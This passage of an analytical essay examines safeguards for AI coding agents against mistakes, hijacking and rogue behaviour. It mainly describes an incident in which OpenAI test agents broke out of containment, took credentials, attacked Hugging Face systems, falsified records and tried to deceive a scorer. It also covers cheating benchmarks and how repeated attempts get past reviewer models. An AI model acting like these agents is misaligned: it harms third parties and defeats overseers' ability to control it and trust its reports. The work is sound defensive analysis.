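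Fixed tests also become easier as models improve and developers learn from published attacks. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a recent model resisted every attack selected from an existing benchmark, even with no defense. When the researchers generated new attacks, 17.5% succeeded without a defense and 2.5% with CaMeL. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only about 40 new cases, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the old cases had not revealed the weakness. Peters-Gill and colleagues similarly caution about finding no successful attacks against GPT-5.5 in their own tests, noting that attackers in a large public competition had some success against every leading model tested.

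A fixed test is still useful for checking whether a new version has become worse, or whether a model resists attacks already in circulation. But it cannot show that the model will resist future attacks, and Anthropic doesn't appear to promise that it will. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that Rehberger paraphrased the company's reply to him as saying that auto mode relies on a "best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee".

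A firmer limit has to restrict what the agent can access, for instance by giving it a read-only database credential. This limit can fail too, for example if the database has a bug or the agent finds another credential, but the attacker cannot get past it just by rewording the instruction.

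## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: agents that broke containment

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack when the agents got past the isolation around the test. They reached OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. No attacker was involved, unlike when an agent is hijacked.

### From the first signs to disclosure

The technical report that OpenAI published on August 26 gives these dates:

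- May: During training, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service. Some reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed.
- June 26–27: Agents gained administrator access to the shared service. A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a hacking test but advised that the test could continue.
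- July 4–6: The agents' activity overloaded the service. OpenAI discovered the break-in while investigating the outage, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service.
- July 7–8: The tests resumed, and agents were on the internet again by July 8.
- July 11–13: Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems.
- July 16: Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.
- July 19–21: An alert about odd activity in OpenAI's own research systems led its investigators to the agents. They connected the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day, and OpenAI announced this on July 21.

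The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories and obtained production credentials and some internal data. They also gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its products or customer data.

OpenAI was slow to notice. Its alert came eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face began and three days after Hugging Face announced it. On July 17, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. The companies made the connection when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

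OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But an alert helps only if someone acts on it, and in June staff let the test continue.

### Unusual conditions

Several features of the incident make it a poor guide to what a coding agent will do in ordinary work. The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI had therefore asked them to hack, though only against the assigned target. Many of the tasks may also have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

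To measure the models' full capabilities, OpenAI had also turned off safeguards. The agents ran without the filters that block dangerous hacking, without the standing instructions used in OpenAI's products, and without Auto-review.

Much of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. It accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once, some with enough budget to run for days. METR estimates that 1,200 of them exchanged messages and 700 joined the attack.

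After the incident, OpenAI tested how much its usual safeguards would have helped. The harness and system prompt from its products could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task to less than 1% of the original rate. But 1% of 700 agents is still seven, and the agent that found working Hugging Face credentials shared them with all the others.

OpenAI also ran Auto-review on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agents in the records were not reacting to denials. They spent days trying to outwit an imagined scorer, so they might well have tried to outwit a real reviewer. An agent that finds a gap in its sandbox can also act without asking Auto-review for permission.

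The problem extended beyond one prototype. The other 5% or so of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, and on July 19 a third OpenAI model used material left over from the earlier activity to regain administrator access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that agents in one of its own hacking tests went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that those agents ran on models from both companies. This extends the finding to another developer's models, but not to everyday programming, because AISI's test was also a hacking test.

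### What the agents were trying to do

In its report, OpenAI calls the agents' actions "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said the models were trying to get test solutions from Hugging Face's database and were "hyperfocused" on that goal.

METR's account is a little different. Many agents already had the hidden string for their task, which they had worked out by cheating. But they believed that a scorer would read the record of their actions and fail anyone who hadn't used the intended flaw. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. METR had an AI agent label the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and one agent could have several:

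| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or shared infrastructure in general | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR did not have time to check these labels in detail. The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) points out that the company's version checked only the string, so the attack gained the agents nothing.

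Many of the agents thought their task was impossible and were trying to get a pass anyway, so "attempting to solve" the tests is not quite accurate. Some stopped trying even to pass. METR found agents that ruined their own chances by running risky experiments because the results might help the rest of the group.

The agents also knew that they were going beyond their task. One reasoned that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. More than 90% of the 533 agents that were exchanging messages before the attack joined in. METR describes one agent that refused outright, and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher because it considered this social engineering. No agent told a human what was happening, and in about 1,300 transcripts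 METR found at most six that considered doing so.

At least a fifth of the agents showed interest in falsifying the record of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, all of them small tests as far as METR could tell. The agents aimed to deceive the automated scorer and rarely wrote about deceiving people. This is somewhat reassuring about their motives, but a false record would also mislead a human investigator.

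### Overreach or rebellion?

One could object that the incident was only an extreme case of overreach. The agents were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set, and there is no sign that they were trying to escape human control for its own sake. When Hugging Face revoked their credentials, some of the remaining agents noted the error and waited for the service to recover. The agent at PocketOS had also run into an obstacle, found a credential that nobody had given it, and used it to finish its task.

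The objection is probably right about motive, and motive matters for prevention. If agents cheat because their tasks are impossible, removing such tasks or rewarding agents for reporting that they can't finish should help. Clear instructions should also help, which fits the large effect of OpenAI's product prompt. These measures would do little against an agent that wanted to escape regardless of its task.

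For permission design, though, the important thing is how an agent responds to a block. These agents met one block after another and treated each as a problem to solve. When OpenAI closed their first route to the internet, they found another within days. A network filter receives the same requests and has to withstand the same search for gaps whether an agent is trying to improve its score or to escape. An agent's behavior is therefore a better test of whether it is rogue than its motive is.

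A harmless goal doesn't limit the damage much either, because extra access is useful for almost any goal. An agent trying to pass a test can end up with another company's production credentials. Two-thirds of the agents in METR's sample sought credentials or infrastructure in general, often without a clear plan for using them.

GPT-5.6 Sol shows why a designer can't settle the threat model by choosing a model. It deleted users' home directories by mistake, but in ExploitGym some copies of it took part in an attack that agents recognized as out of scope. Its behavior differed because of the task, the safeguards and the other agents it worked with.

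Codex stops an agent's turn after three denials in a row. If 1,200 agents each had three attempts, the group would have 3,600, and any agent that succeeded could tell the rest. A designer who expects agents like these would therefore have to apply the limit to all of them together, or to the service under attack.

The incident is weaker evidence about agents that intend harm. METR did not investigate whether these agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The agents also did not hide their intentions in the way OpenAI's warning about scheming describes, since they wrote down most of their plans.

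### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's plan covers much more than the flaws that the agents used. The last column of the table is an interpretation of what each group of changes assumes:

| Area | Main changes | Assumption about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Virtual machines for high-risk code, two separate layers of network limits, fewer indirect routes out | It will search for gaps and may defeat one layer |
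| Credentials | No shared credential for new research workloads, tighter control of model weights | It may misuse whatever it holds, by mistake or on purpose |
| Monitoring | Review of agents' written reasoning, sensors on host machines, tripwires | It will search for gaps, but will also write down its plans |
| Incident response | Severity levels, clear authority to stop a test, staff on call at all hours | It may behave in ways nobody has planned for |
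| Training | Rewards for safe and honest behavior, thresholds for stepping in during training | It can learn to cooperate |

The changes to isolation most clearly treat the agent as an opponent. The old environment had no direct connection to the internet, which would have been enough for an agent that gave up when a download failed. But the agents could reach a shared service that did have a connection. OpenAI now assumes that an agent may take over a program, a service or a whole machine, and wants a second, independent barrier to hold when that happens. It also blocks workloads from changing their own network limits. It is using its own models to attack the environment regularly and find gaps before its agents do, because engineers can accidentally open new gaps as they change the systems.

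Many agents had shared one credential by design, so that they could install software. Removing it was sensible, and would also reduce the damage from an honest mistake. But it did not stop these agents, which set up a new message board on July 8 without needing a credential. Revoking their access was also harder than revoking a malicious employee's access had been for Opexus, because OpenAI had to find and remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

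One of the two main monitoring changes is to add tripwires, such as fake credentials, that ordinary work never touches, so they catch agents that go looking around. The other is to have AI systems read agents' written reasoning during training and testing. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning sign. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Reading their reasoning would have worked well on the July agents, which described their attempts at deception quite openly. It would work less well on an agent that kept its plans out of its written reasoning. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

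Better incident response might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face without any new technology. One team had seen agents using the message board in late May, but the leaders handling the July outage didn't grasp the significance of this. Under the new plan, attempts to cross a boundary and unauthorized communication between agents will trigger an escalation, and OpenAI will specify who can stop a test. These rules are useful because staff can follow them without knowing the agent's motive, which they rarely know when an alert arrives.

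OpenAI is trying to change the agent itself only through training. Its investigation found that earlier training had sometimes rewarded the wrong behavior. One agent, whose task was to recreate a hidden program, broke into where the original was stored, copied it and earned a high reward. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model. OpenAI is now adding rewards for honesty about failures and training agents to be more careful with messages from other agents. This should make another incident less likely, but the barriers still have to contain the agent if the training fails.

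METR did not independently check these changes, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the safeguards and the repairs. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. They found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, so their account may be too favorable to the agents. OpenAI says it also hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to confirm its main findings and help identify improvements.

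### How cooperative current models are

The best recent comparison of models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

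Cheating rates run from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. With only 25 scenarios, small differences among the best models may not mean much, but the gap between 1% and 50% is large enough to matter.

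Cheating on a task is weaker evidence of a rogue agent than resisting control is. An agent can cheat because it has found a shortcut and nobody has tried to stop it, and it might stop as soon as someone objects. Resisting control means carrying on after a refusal, for example by disabling a monitor or finding another way past a block. Some of what Gray Swan counts as cheating isn't clearly dishonest. In one case Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a large file that another team was still using, which looks more like overreach or an honest mistake.

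Still, the two are connected. InternetUA cites an Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously, and the July attack grew out of attempts to cheat. A high rate is therefore a good reason for caution, but a low rate is less informative because an agent that rarely takes shortcuts on easy tasks may act differently when its task is impossible or others are cheating.

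Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how agents influence one another in 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% did when the system had accepted the teammate's cheat. When agents saw that an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. A permission system that refuses one agent's action may therefore need to hide the attempt from the others.

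Instructions reduce cheating but don't eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on hacking tasks and found that a strict prompt, which listed forbidden behavior and threatened automatic failure, cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four models cheated more under one of the stricter prompts. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web toward probing the test's infrastructure, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on a sandbox.

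In everyday use, overreach seems much more common than attempts to get around limits. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents. An AI model labeled 43.4% of them as overeagerness, 6.6% as unauthorized access and 1.4% as misuse of credentials. Nobody has verified the complaints, and users may never notice an agent that works around a block. Still, the complaints fit the view that a developer can usually expect cooperation from one leading model on a task it can finish. There is much less reason to expect it from a large group of agents that run for days, can communicate, and have a task that may be impossible.

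## Which safeguards work against mistakes and which against an opponent

Three calculations show how much value a safeguard can lose when the agent stops cooperating. They use round numbers for illustration, except for the 17% in one of them, which is auto mode's measured miss rate on real overreach.

### Three illustrative calculations

Suppose 100 different commands would do the same damage to a database, and a deny list blocks 98 of them. If an agent runs one of the 100 by accident, and each is equally likely, it gets through 2% of the time. An agent that knows the list gets through every time by picking one of the two missing commands. Blocking one more command cuts the rate for accidents to 1%, but the informed agent still gets through every time by using the one that remains.

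An agent that wants to do the damage but doesn't know which commands are blocked is harder to stop than one that makes a mistake, and easier to stop than an opponent who has read the list. If it tries the commands in random order, it needs about 34 attempts on average to find one that isn't blocked, and has a 6% chance of finding one in its first three. Stopping an agent after a few refusals therefore makes an incomplete list much more useful against this kind of guessing, but makes no difference against someone who has read the list.

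Real mistakes aren't spread evenly over the possible commands, because a model tends to write a given command the same way each time. A list may therefore stop far more than 98% of accidents if it covers the usual form, and hardly any if it doesn't. Anthropic, which keeps a list of overly broad allow rules that auto mode suspends, concedes that any such list will "inevitably be incomplete".

If a reviewer model misses 17% of dangerous actions, an agent that stops when refused gets a dangerous action approved 17% of the time. An agent that tries up to three times succeeds 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³), if the misses are independent. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row, so that limit allows roughly a 43% chance of success. Its other limit, 20 refusals in a session, is much looser, since 20 independent attempts would succeed at least once 98% of the time.

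The assumption of independence could be wrong in either direction. If the reviewer always gave the same verdict on the same action, repeating the action would gain nothing and the rate would stay at 17%, but the verdicts of Claude Code's reviewer vary from one pass to the next. An agent could also exceed 43% by learning from each refusal. Codex gives the agent a reason when it refuses an action, which makes sense for a cooperative agent but would also help an adversarial one work out what to change. Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of its denials.

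Two reviewers who each miss 10% of dangerous actions will together miss 1% if their misses are independent and 10% if they miss the same actions. These rates are averages, so they don't limit an opponent who has found an action that both reviewers reliably miss. But such actions are harder to find when they make up only 1% of dangerous actions, which helps if someone is counting failed attempts.

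A limit on effects has no comparable miss rate, since a database account that can't delete tables refuses all 100 commands alike.

### Crash faults and Byzantine faults

Designers of distributed systems have long faced a similar choice about which failures to assume, and they know exactly how many machines each assumption requires. They want several machines to agree, for example on the order of changes to shared data, even if some fail. A machine with a crash fault simply stops. A machine with a Byzantine fault can do anything, including sending conflicting messages to different machines. In standard settings, where messages can arrive late, agreement despite *f* crashed machines needs 2*f* + 1 machines in total, and agreement despite *f* Byzantine ones needs 3*f* + 1. Tolerating one failure therefore takes three machines if it is a crash and four if it is Byzantine.

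The difference comes from how groups of machines overlap. With *n* machines, the system can't wait for more than *n* − *f* replies, because *f* machines may never answer. Any two groups of *n* − *f* have at least *n* − 2*f* members in common. If machines only crash, one common member is enough to carry a decision from one group to the other, so *n* must be at least 2*f* + 1. If *f* machines may send false replies, the groups need at least *f* + 1 common members to guarantee that one is reliable, so *n* must be at least 3*f* + 1.

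Allowing for machines that send false messages therefore takes one extra machine for each failure tolerated. Many companies leave out these extra machines for databases in their own data centers, where they expect machines to break but not to send false messages. Public blockchains must tolerate false messages too, because strangers run the machines.

However, a mistake-prone agent isn't much like a crashed machine, which stops responding. An agent that has confused production with the test copy may report that all went well. In this theory, a machine that sends wrong answers has a Byzantine fault, even if the cause is an innocent bug. Both formulas also hold only while no more than *f* machines are faulty. Seven machines can tolerate two Byzantine faults, but seven copies of one model that all read the same planted instruction may all fail at once.

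### Ten safeguards and three kinds of agent

The verdicts in this table are judgments, each supported by a case. "Strong" means the safeguard would probably prevent most of the harm by itself, "partial" means it would help with some of the harm or only under certain conditions, and "weak" means it would help little.

| Safeguard | Mistake-prone agent | Hijacked agent | Rogue agent |
|---|---|---|---|
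| Instructions | Partial: Claude Code never overstepped when told its scope, but Replit's agent ignored a code freeze | Weak: a stranger's comment in a bug report can pass for part of the task | Partial: OpenAI's product prompt and harness cut attacks outside the task by over 99% in later tests |
| Approval prompts | Weak if frequent: testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands | Weak: the prompt shows the command, not the planted comment behind it | Weak: OpenAI warns that a scheming agent's request may look harmless |
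| Deny lists | Partial: Nuro blocks recursive deletes this way, but few would have foreseen the HOME error | Weak: NVIDIA sees them mainly as a backup for the sandbox | Weak: OpenAI closed one route to the internet and its agents found another |
| Reviewer models | Partial: auto mode missed 8% of unauthorized actions with the scope stated, 67% without | Partial: Auto-review and the sandbox cut successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by 69% | Weak: 93% of actions in OpenAI's snapshot never reached the reviewer |
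| Sandboxes | Strong: one would have stopped most of GPT-5.6 Sol's home directory deletions | Strong: by default, a command in Codex's sandbox can read a private key but not send it anywhere | Partial: OpenAI's agents broke out of containment in July |
| Narrow credentials | Strong: a token only for domains could not have deleted PocketOS's volume | Strong: an agent with access only for a display bug can't delete a production table | Partial: one of the July agents found working credentials and shared them with the rest |
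| Undo | Strong: with Railway's 48-hour delay, PocketOS could have canceled the deletion | Partial: YoloFS can restore files but can't recall a leaked key | Partial: Railway's separate backups should survive if the agent can't reach them |
| Two-person approval | Strong: a reviewer would probably have stopped a plan to delete Cost Explorer's environment | Partial: a troll's report got a GitLab employee's account deleted despite a review | Partial: the approver should be a person, since over 90% of the July agents in contact with one another joined the attack |
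| Protected logs | Partial: they help with repairs, but an ordinary log would do, as nobody at GitLab was hiding anything | Partial: OpenAI can trace an odd Codex action back to the user's request, but only afterward | Partial: they are needed most here, since 7% of the July transcripts had false entries |
| Fast revocation | Weak: PocketOS's deletion took nine seconds | Partial: it ends the use of a stolen key, but can't undo a theft | Partial: OpenAI had to remove 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created |

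Sandboxes and narrow credentials work better against an opponent than safeguards that rely on the judgment of the agent, a reviewer model or a tired user.

The hijacked and rogue columns differ mainly because a company has more ways to prevent hijacking. An attacker has to reach the agent through something it reads, so keeping strangers' text away from an agent with powerful access removes the opportunity, though it doesn't stop an agent from going rogue. A careful prompt and a task the agent can finish may reduce rogue behavior, but the company still can't control what an attacker writes.

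### Changing a production database, designed twice

Anthropic's log of misbehaving agents includes attempts to run migrations on a production database, but sometimes a company wants an agent to run one. Suppose a holiday-home rental company asks an agent to move customers' phone numbers from the customer table into a new table, so that each customer can have several, and then remove the old column. The times and quantities in this example are assumed.

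If the company is worried only about mistakes, it could arrange the work like this:

1. The agent gets a credential for a recent copy of the database, and none for production. It writes the change as a script and tests it on the copy.
2. The script creates and fills the new table but leaves the old column alone. For the next week, the company's software writes each new number to both places. Removing the column is a separate job after that.
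3. The company backs up the production database and restores the backup to a spare server to make sure it works. This takes an hour.
4. The agent asks to run the script on production. The prompt names the database, states that it is the live one and gives the number of rows affected. An engineer spends 15 minutes checking this and approves it.
5. The agent gets a production credential that lasts one hour. It can read the customer table and create new tables, but can't change or delete existing ones.
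6. The script counts the phone numbers in both places and cancels the change if the totals differ.

The safeguards add an hour and a quarter. Leaving the old column in place probably saves the most work if something goes wrong. If the script removed the column at once, undoing the change might mean restoring the whole backup and losing every booking made since. At 100 bookings an hour, an error unnoticed for three hours would mean losing 300 bookings. With the column still there, the company only has to switch its software back.

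An adversarial agent could still do a lot of harm under this design. It could read every customer's phone number and send the list to someone. It could also get one script approved and run another, or write a script that passes the count but swaps some customers' numbers. The company would have to add several things:

| Stage | Designed for mistakes | Added for an adversary | Cost of the addition |
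|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Agent reads the request and the discussion around it | An engineer writes a specification, and the agent sees only that and the names of the tables and columns | 30 minutes, and the agent misses useful background |
| Testing | Recent copy of the real data | Invented data, in a sandbox with no network | Oddities in the real data don't show up |
| Approval | One engineer checks the prompt | Two engineers each spend an hour reading the script itself | Two hours of work, and a wait until the next morning |
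| Running the script | Agent runs it with a one-hour credential | Agent never holds a production credential. A release program runs the exact file that the engineers approved, and only if every statement is of a permitted kind | Some weeks to build, and it refuses some legitimate scripts |
| Checking | Script counts the phone numbers | A program that the agent didn't write compares every number | Another hour |
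| Recovery | Tested backup, old column kept for a week | Backups and logs under an account that neither the agent nor the release program can use, old column kept for a month | More accounts and duplicate data to look after |

The change now takes about a day, and the engineers spend two and a half hours on it instead of 15 minutes. That is manageable for a company that changes its database once a month. A company that makes ten such changes a day would need about three engineers working on them full time, and might reasonably decide to write the scripts without an agent.

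Less obviously, the invented data makes honest mistakes more likely. Perhaps some customers typed two numbers into one field. An agent testing on real records would find these entries, but one testing on neat invented records would write a script that fails on them. The release program could test the script on a full copy of the database and report only the number of failed rows to the agent. That reveals little of the data, but the agent then has to guess what is wrong with the rows, or an engineer has to look at them.

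Some risk remains even then, because two engineers can miss a well-hidden flaw in a script, and the agent may also be writing the software that will use the new table. The company could have an engineer write the command that removes the old column, since it is a single line and the only step that destroys data.

### Four positions on what to assume

Anthropic aims to block dangerous actions whatever their cause. Its reviewer tries to judge what an action does, so if an agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer evaluates the script. Anthropic says this review complements monitoring of the model's written reasoning, which can catch an agent whose actions look harmless but whose reasoning reveals harmful intent.

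The cause of an unauthorized action still matters when one agent delegates work to another. The delegating agent's instructions take the place of the user's message, so everything the sub-agent does looks authorized. Auto mode therefore reviews the task when it is delegated, while it is still recognizable as the agent's own idea. It also reviews the sub-agent's actions at the end, in case something the sub-agent read has hijacked it, but then it only adds a warning to the results.

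OpenAI separates the threats more explicitly, testing Auto-review on overreach and prompt injection but relying on other methods against scheming. Trębacz and colleagues argue that an agent shouldn't judge its own requests, because the pressure to finish a task encourages it to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. This argument applies to well-meaning agents too.

The two approaches operate similarly, since each company sends all actions that need review to one reviewer with one policy. Anthropic also measured overreach and data leaks separately. OpenAI's approach is more useful to a company choosing its safeguards, because OpenAI names a threat that the reviewer doesn't cover. When the reviewer has to judge a command without reliable information about why the agent wrote it, Anthropic's approach is more useful.

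In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Nadella (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, wants companies to start by distrusting models. He sets aside the problem of alignment and treats control as an engineering problem. Nobody can trace a model's behavior to particular training data or weights, as one can trace ordinary software's behavior to a line of code. A company that gives a model access to sensitive data remains responsible for what the model does, whatever assurances the provider gives. Nadella concludes that the controls on what a model can access and do must sit outside the model.

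He compares models to insiders because any capable actor with access to important systems "can make mistakes or be compromised", not because he thinks models are necessarily malicious. For containment, though, he assumes the model is already compromised. He wants a tamper-proof record of every meaningful action and a person who can stop a model partway through a task. He also wants to prevent any model from verifying its own work or controlling the evidence about its own behavior.

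Auto mode and Auto-review may not fully meet that last demand. In Auto mode, a Claude model reviews Claude's actions, and in Auto-review, a Codex agent reviews Codex's. The reviewer runs separately in both cases, so neither agent approves its own requests, but an agent and its reviewer may share a blind spot. Nadella supports using models to test one another, but he worries that a company will end up with one opaque model monitoring another inside an opaque harness, which he calls "nested black boxes".

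His case is strong on access but weaker on observation. He calls visible reasoning non-negotiable, but admits that nobody yet knows how to make a model's account of itself consistently faithful. AISI found in December that models are becoming harder to monitor, which makes his demand even more difficult to meet. His comparison with insiders also barely addresses how fast agents act or how many identical copies a company may run, so the usual controls on staff need some changes.

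According to Neely's *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (2026), Nadella told an audience in Sydney in November that "some of these models" should count as insider risks, though he may not have meant every model. He also said that every agent needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail. Microsoft sells software for managing identities and permissions, so it would benefit if companies took this advice. Microsoft hasn't always described AI as an insider risk. Its *Beware of double agents* (2025) warned that some agents might turn against the companies using them, but said that successful organizations would treat AI "as a teammate, not a threat". This was advice about workplace culture, and a teammate can have limited access, so it doesn't flatly contradict Nadella.

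Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct instead aims to change how the model behaves. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the company's AI division, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Microsoft published the draft on September 14, partly in response to hacking campaigns that used AI agents, although Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026) notes that the company did not mention the Hugging Face incident.

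Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, gives the details that matter most for permissions:

- The code ranks above the policies of the organization that deploys the model, which rank above the user's preferences.
- Models should have the minimum privileges they need, and should show operations with lasting effects before running them.
- Files, web pages, tool results and other AI systems have no authority over the model by default.
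- Long-running work has an agreed stopping point, and the model needs new authorization to continue past it.
- Models must never resist shutdown or hide their actions from human auditors.
- A model should fail its task if succeeding would mean a significant violation of the code.

In *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, Gibson (2026) writes that a model must not expand its goals on its own, and that its sub-agents must work under limits at least as strict as its own.

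These are good rules for a mistake-prone agent. If the agent at PocketOS had followed them, it would have reported its credential problem and left the task unfinished. The rule about files and web pages is also the right one for prompt injection, but a model that could follow it reliably wouldn't be vulnerable. A model that has learned to work around its limits may do the same with the code. Hennis advises companies to treat the code as evidence about a model, not as a control.

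So far, the draft code also applies only to Microsoft's own MAI models, not to the other companies' models that Microsoft hosts. Microsoft wasn't yet using it in training when it published the draft, and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code and Nadella's essay are reasonably compatible, since the code might reduce how often a model tests its limits, while outside controls have to work when it does.

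### Whether planning for the worst covers everything

A single enforced limit that stops an agent trying to get past it should also stop one that runs into it by accident. If an adversary can't do any harm with an account, a confused agent can't either. When a company sets a limit like this, it can assume an adversary and ignore the other kinds of agent.

A stricter safeguard can let more dangerous actions through if people can turn it off. Suppose a strict reviewer misses 2% of dangerous actions but is so disruptive that 30% of users disable it, while a lenient reviewer misses 17% and only 5% disable it. If all users face the same number of dangerous actions and have no other protection, about 31% of those actions get through with the strict reviewer (0.7 × 2% + 30%) and 21% with the lenient one (0.95 × 17% + 5%). The strict reviewer would let fewer through only if less than about 20% of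 users disabled it.

Many Claude Code users turn approvals off. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it described a 17% miss rate as a substantial improvement for them, but arguably a step backward for anyone who carefully checked every action.

Averages matter less against an adversary, who may need only one unprotected user. In a company with 100 developers, five would have no review even with the lenient reviewer. The company could make its safeguards compulsory, as OpenAI did when it barred its staff from using Codex with full access. But if a compulsory safeguard keeps interrupting people, they look for exceptions, such as the blanket approvals for Python commands inside OpenAI. Compulsion works best for limits that people rarely notice, such as a credential that can't delete tables or a backup account that no agent can use.

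Planning for the worst has other problems besides friction. Some defenses against attackers make mistakes more likely or harder to catch, as the invented phone numbers did and as auto mode does by hiding command results from its reviewer. Others, such as Meta's Rule of Two, don't address mistakes. A company that planned only for attackers might also neglect easy measures that help a cooperative agent, such as giving databases clear names or explaining why it refused a command.

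It therefore makes more sense to base the choice between planning for mistakes and planning for an adversary on the kind of access than on the model. A company can find out what a credential can destroy and whether it could recover, but it can't be sure how a model will behave under pressure. In a project folder with good snapshots and no secrets, it can plan mainly for mistakes and let the agent work with few interruptions. For production credentials, customer data, backups, logs and the agent's own permission settings, it should assume an adversary, because a single successful attack could do irreversible damage or disable the other safeguards.

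The stricter assumption also becomes more reasonable if the agent reads text from strangers or runs for days alongside other agents that can pass on what they find. The agent moving the phone numbers could work under the lighter rules while it writes its script and tests it on invented data. The stricter rules would apply when the script goes to the release program, and the engineers' two hours of reading are most useful at that point.
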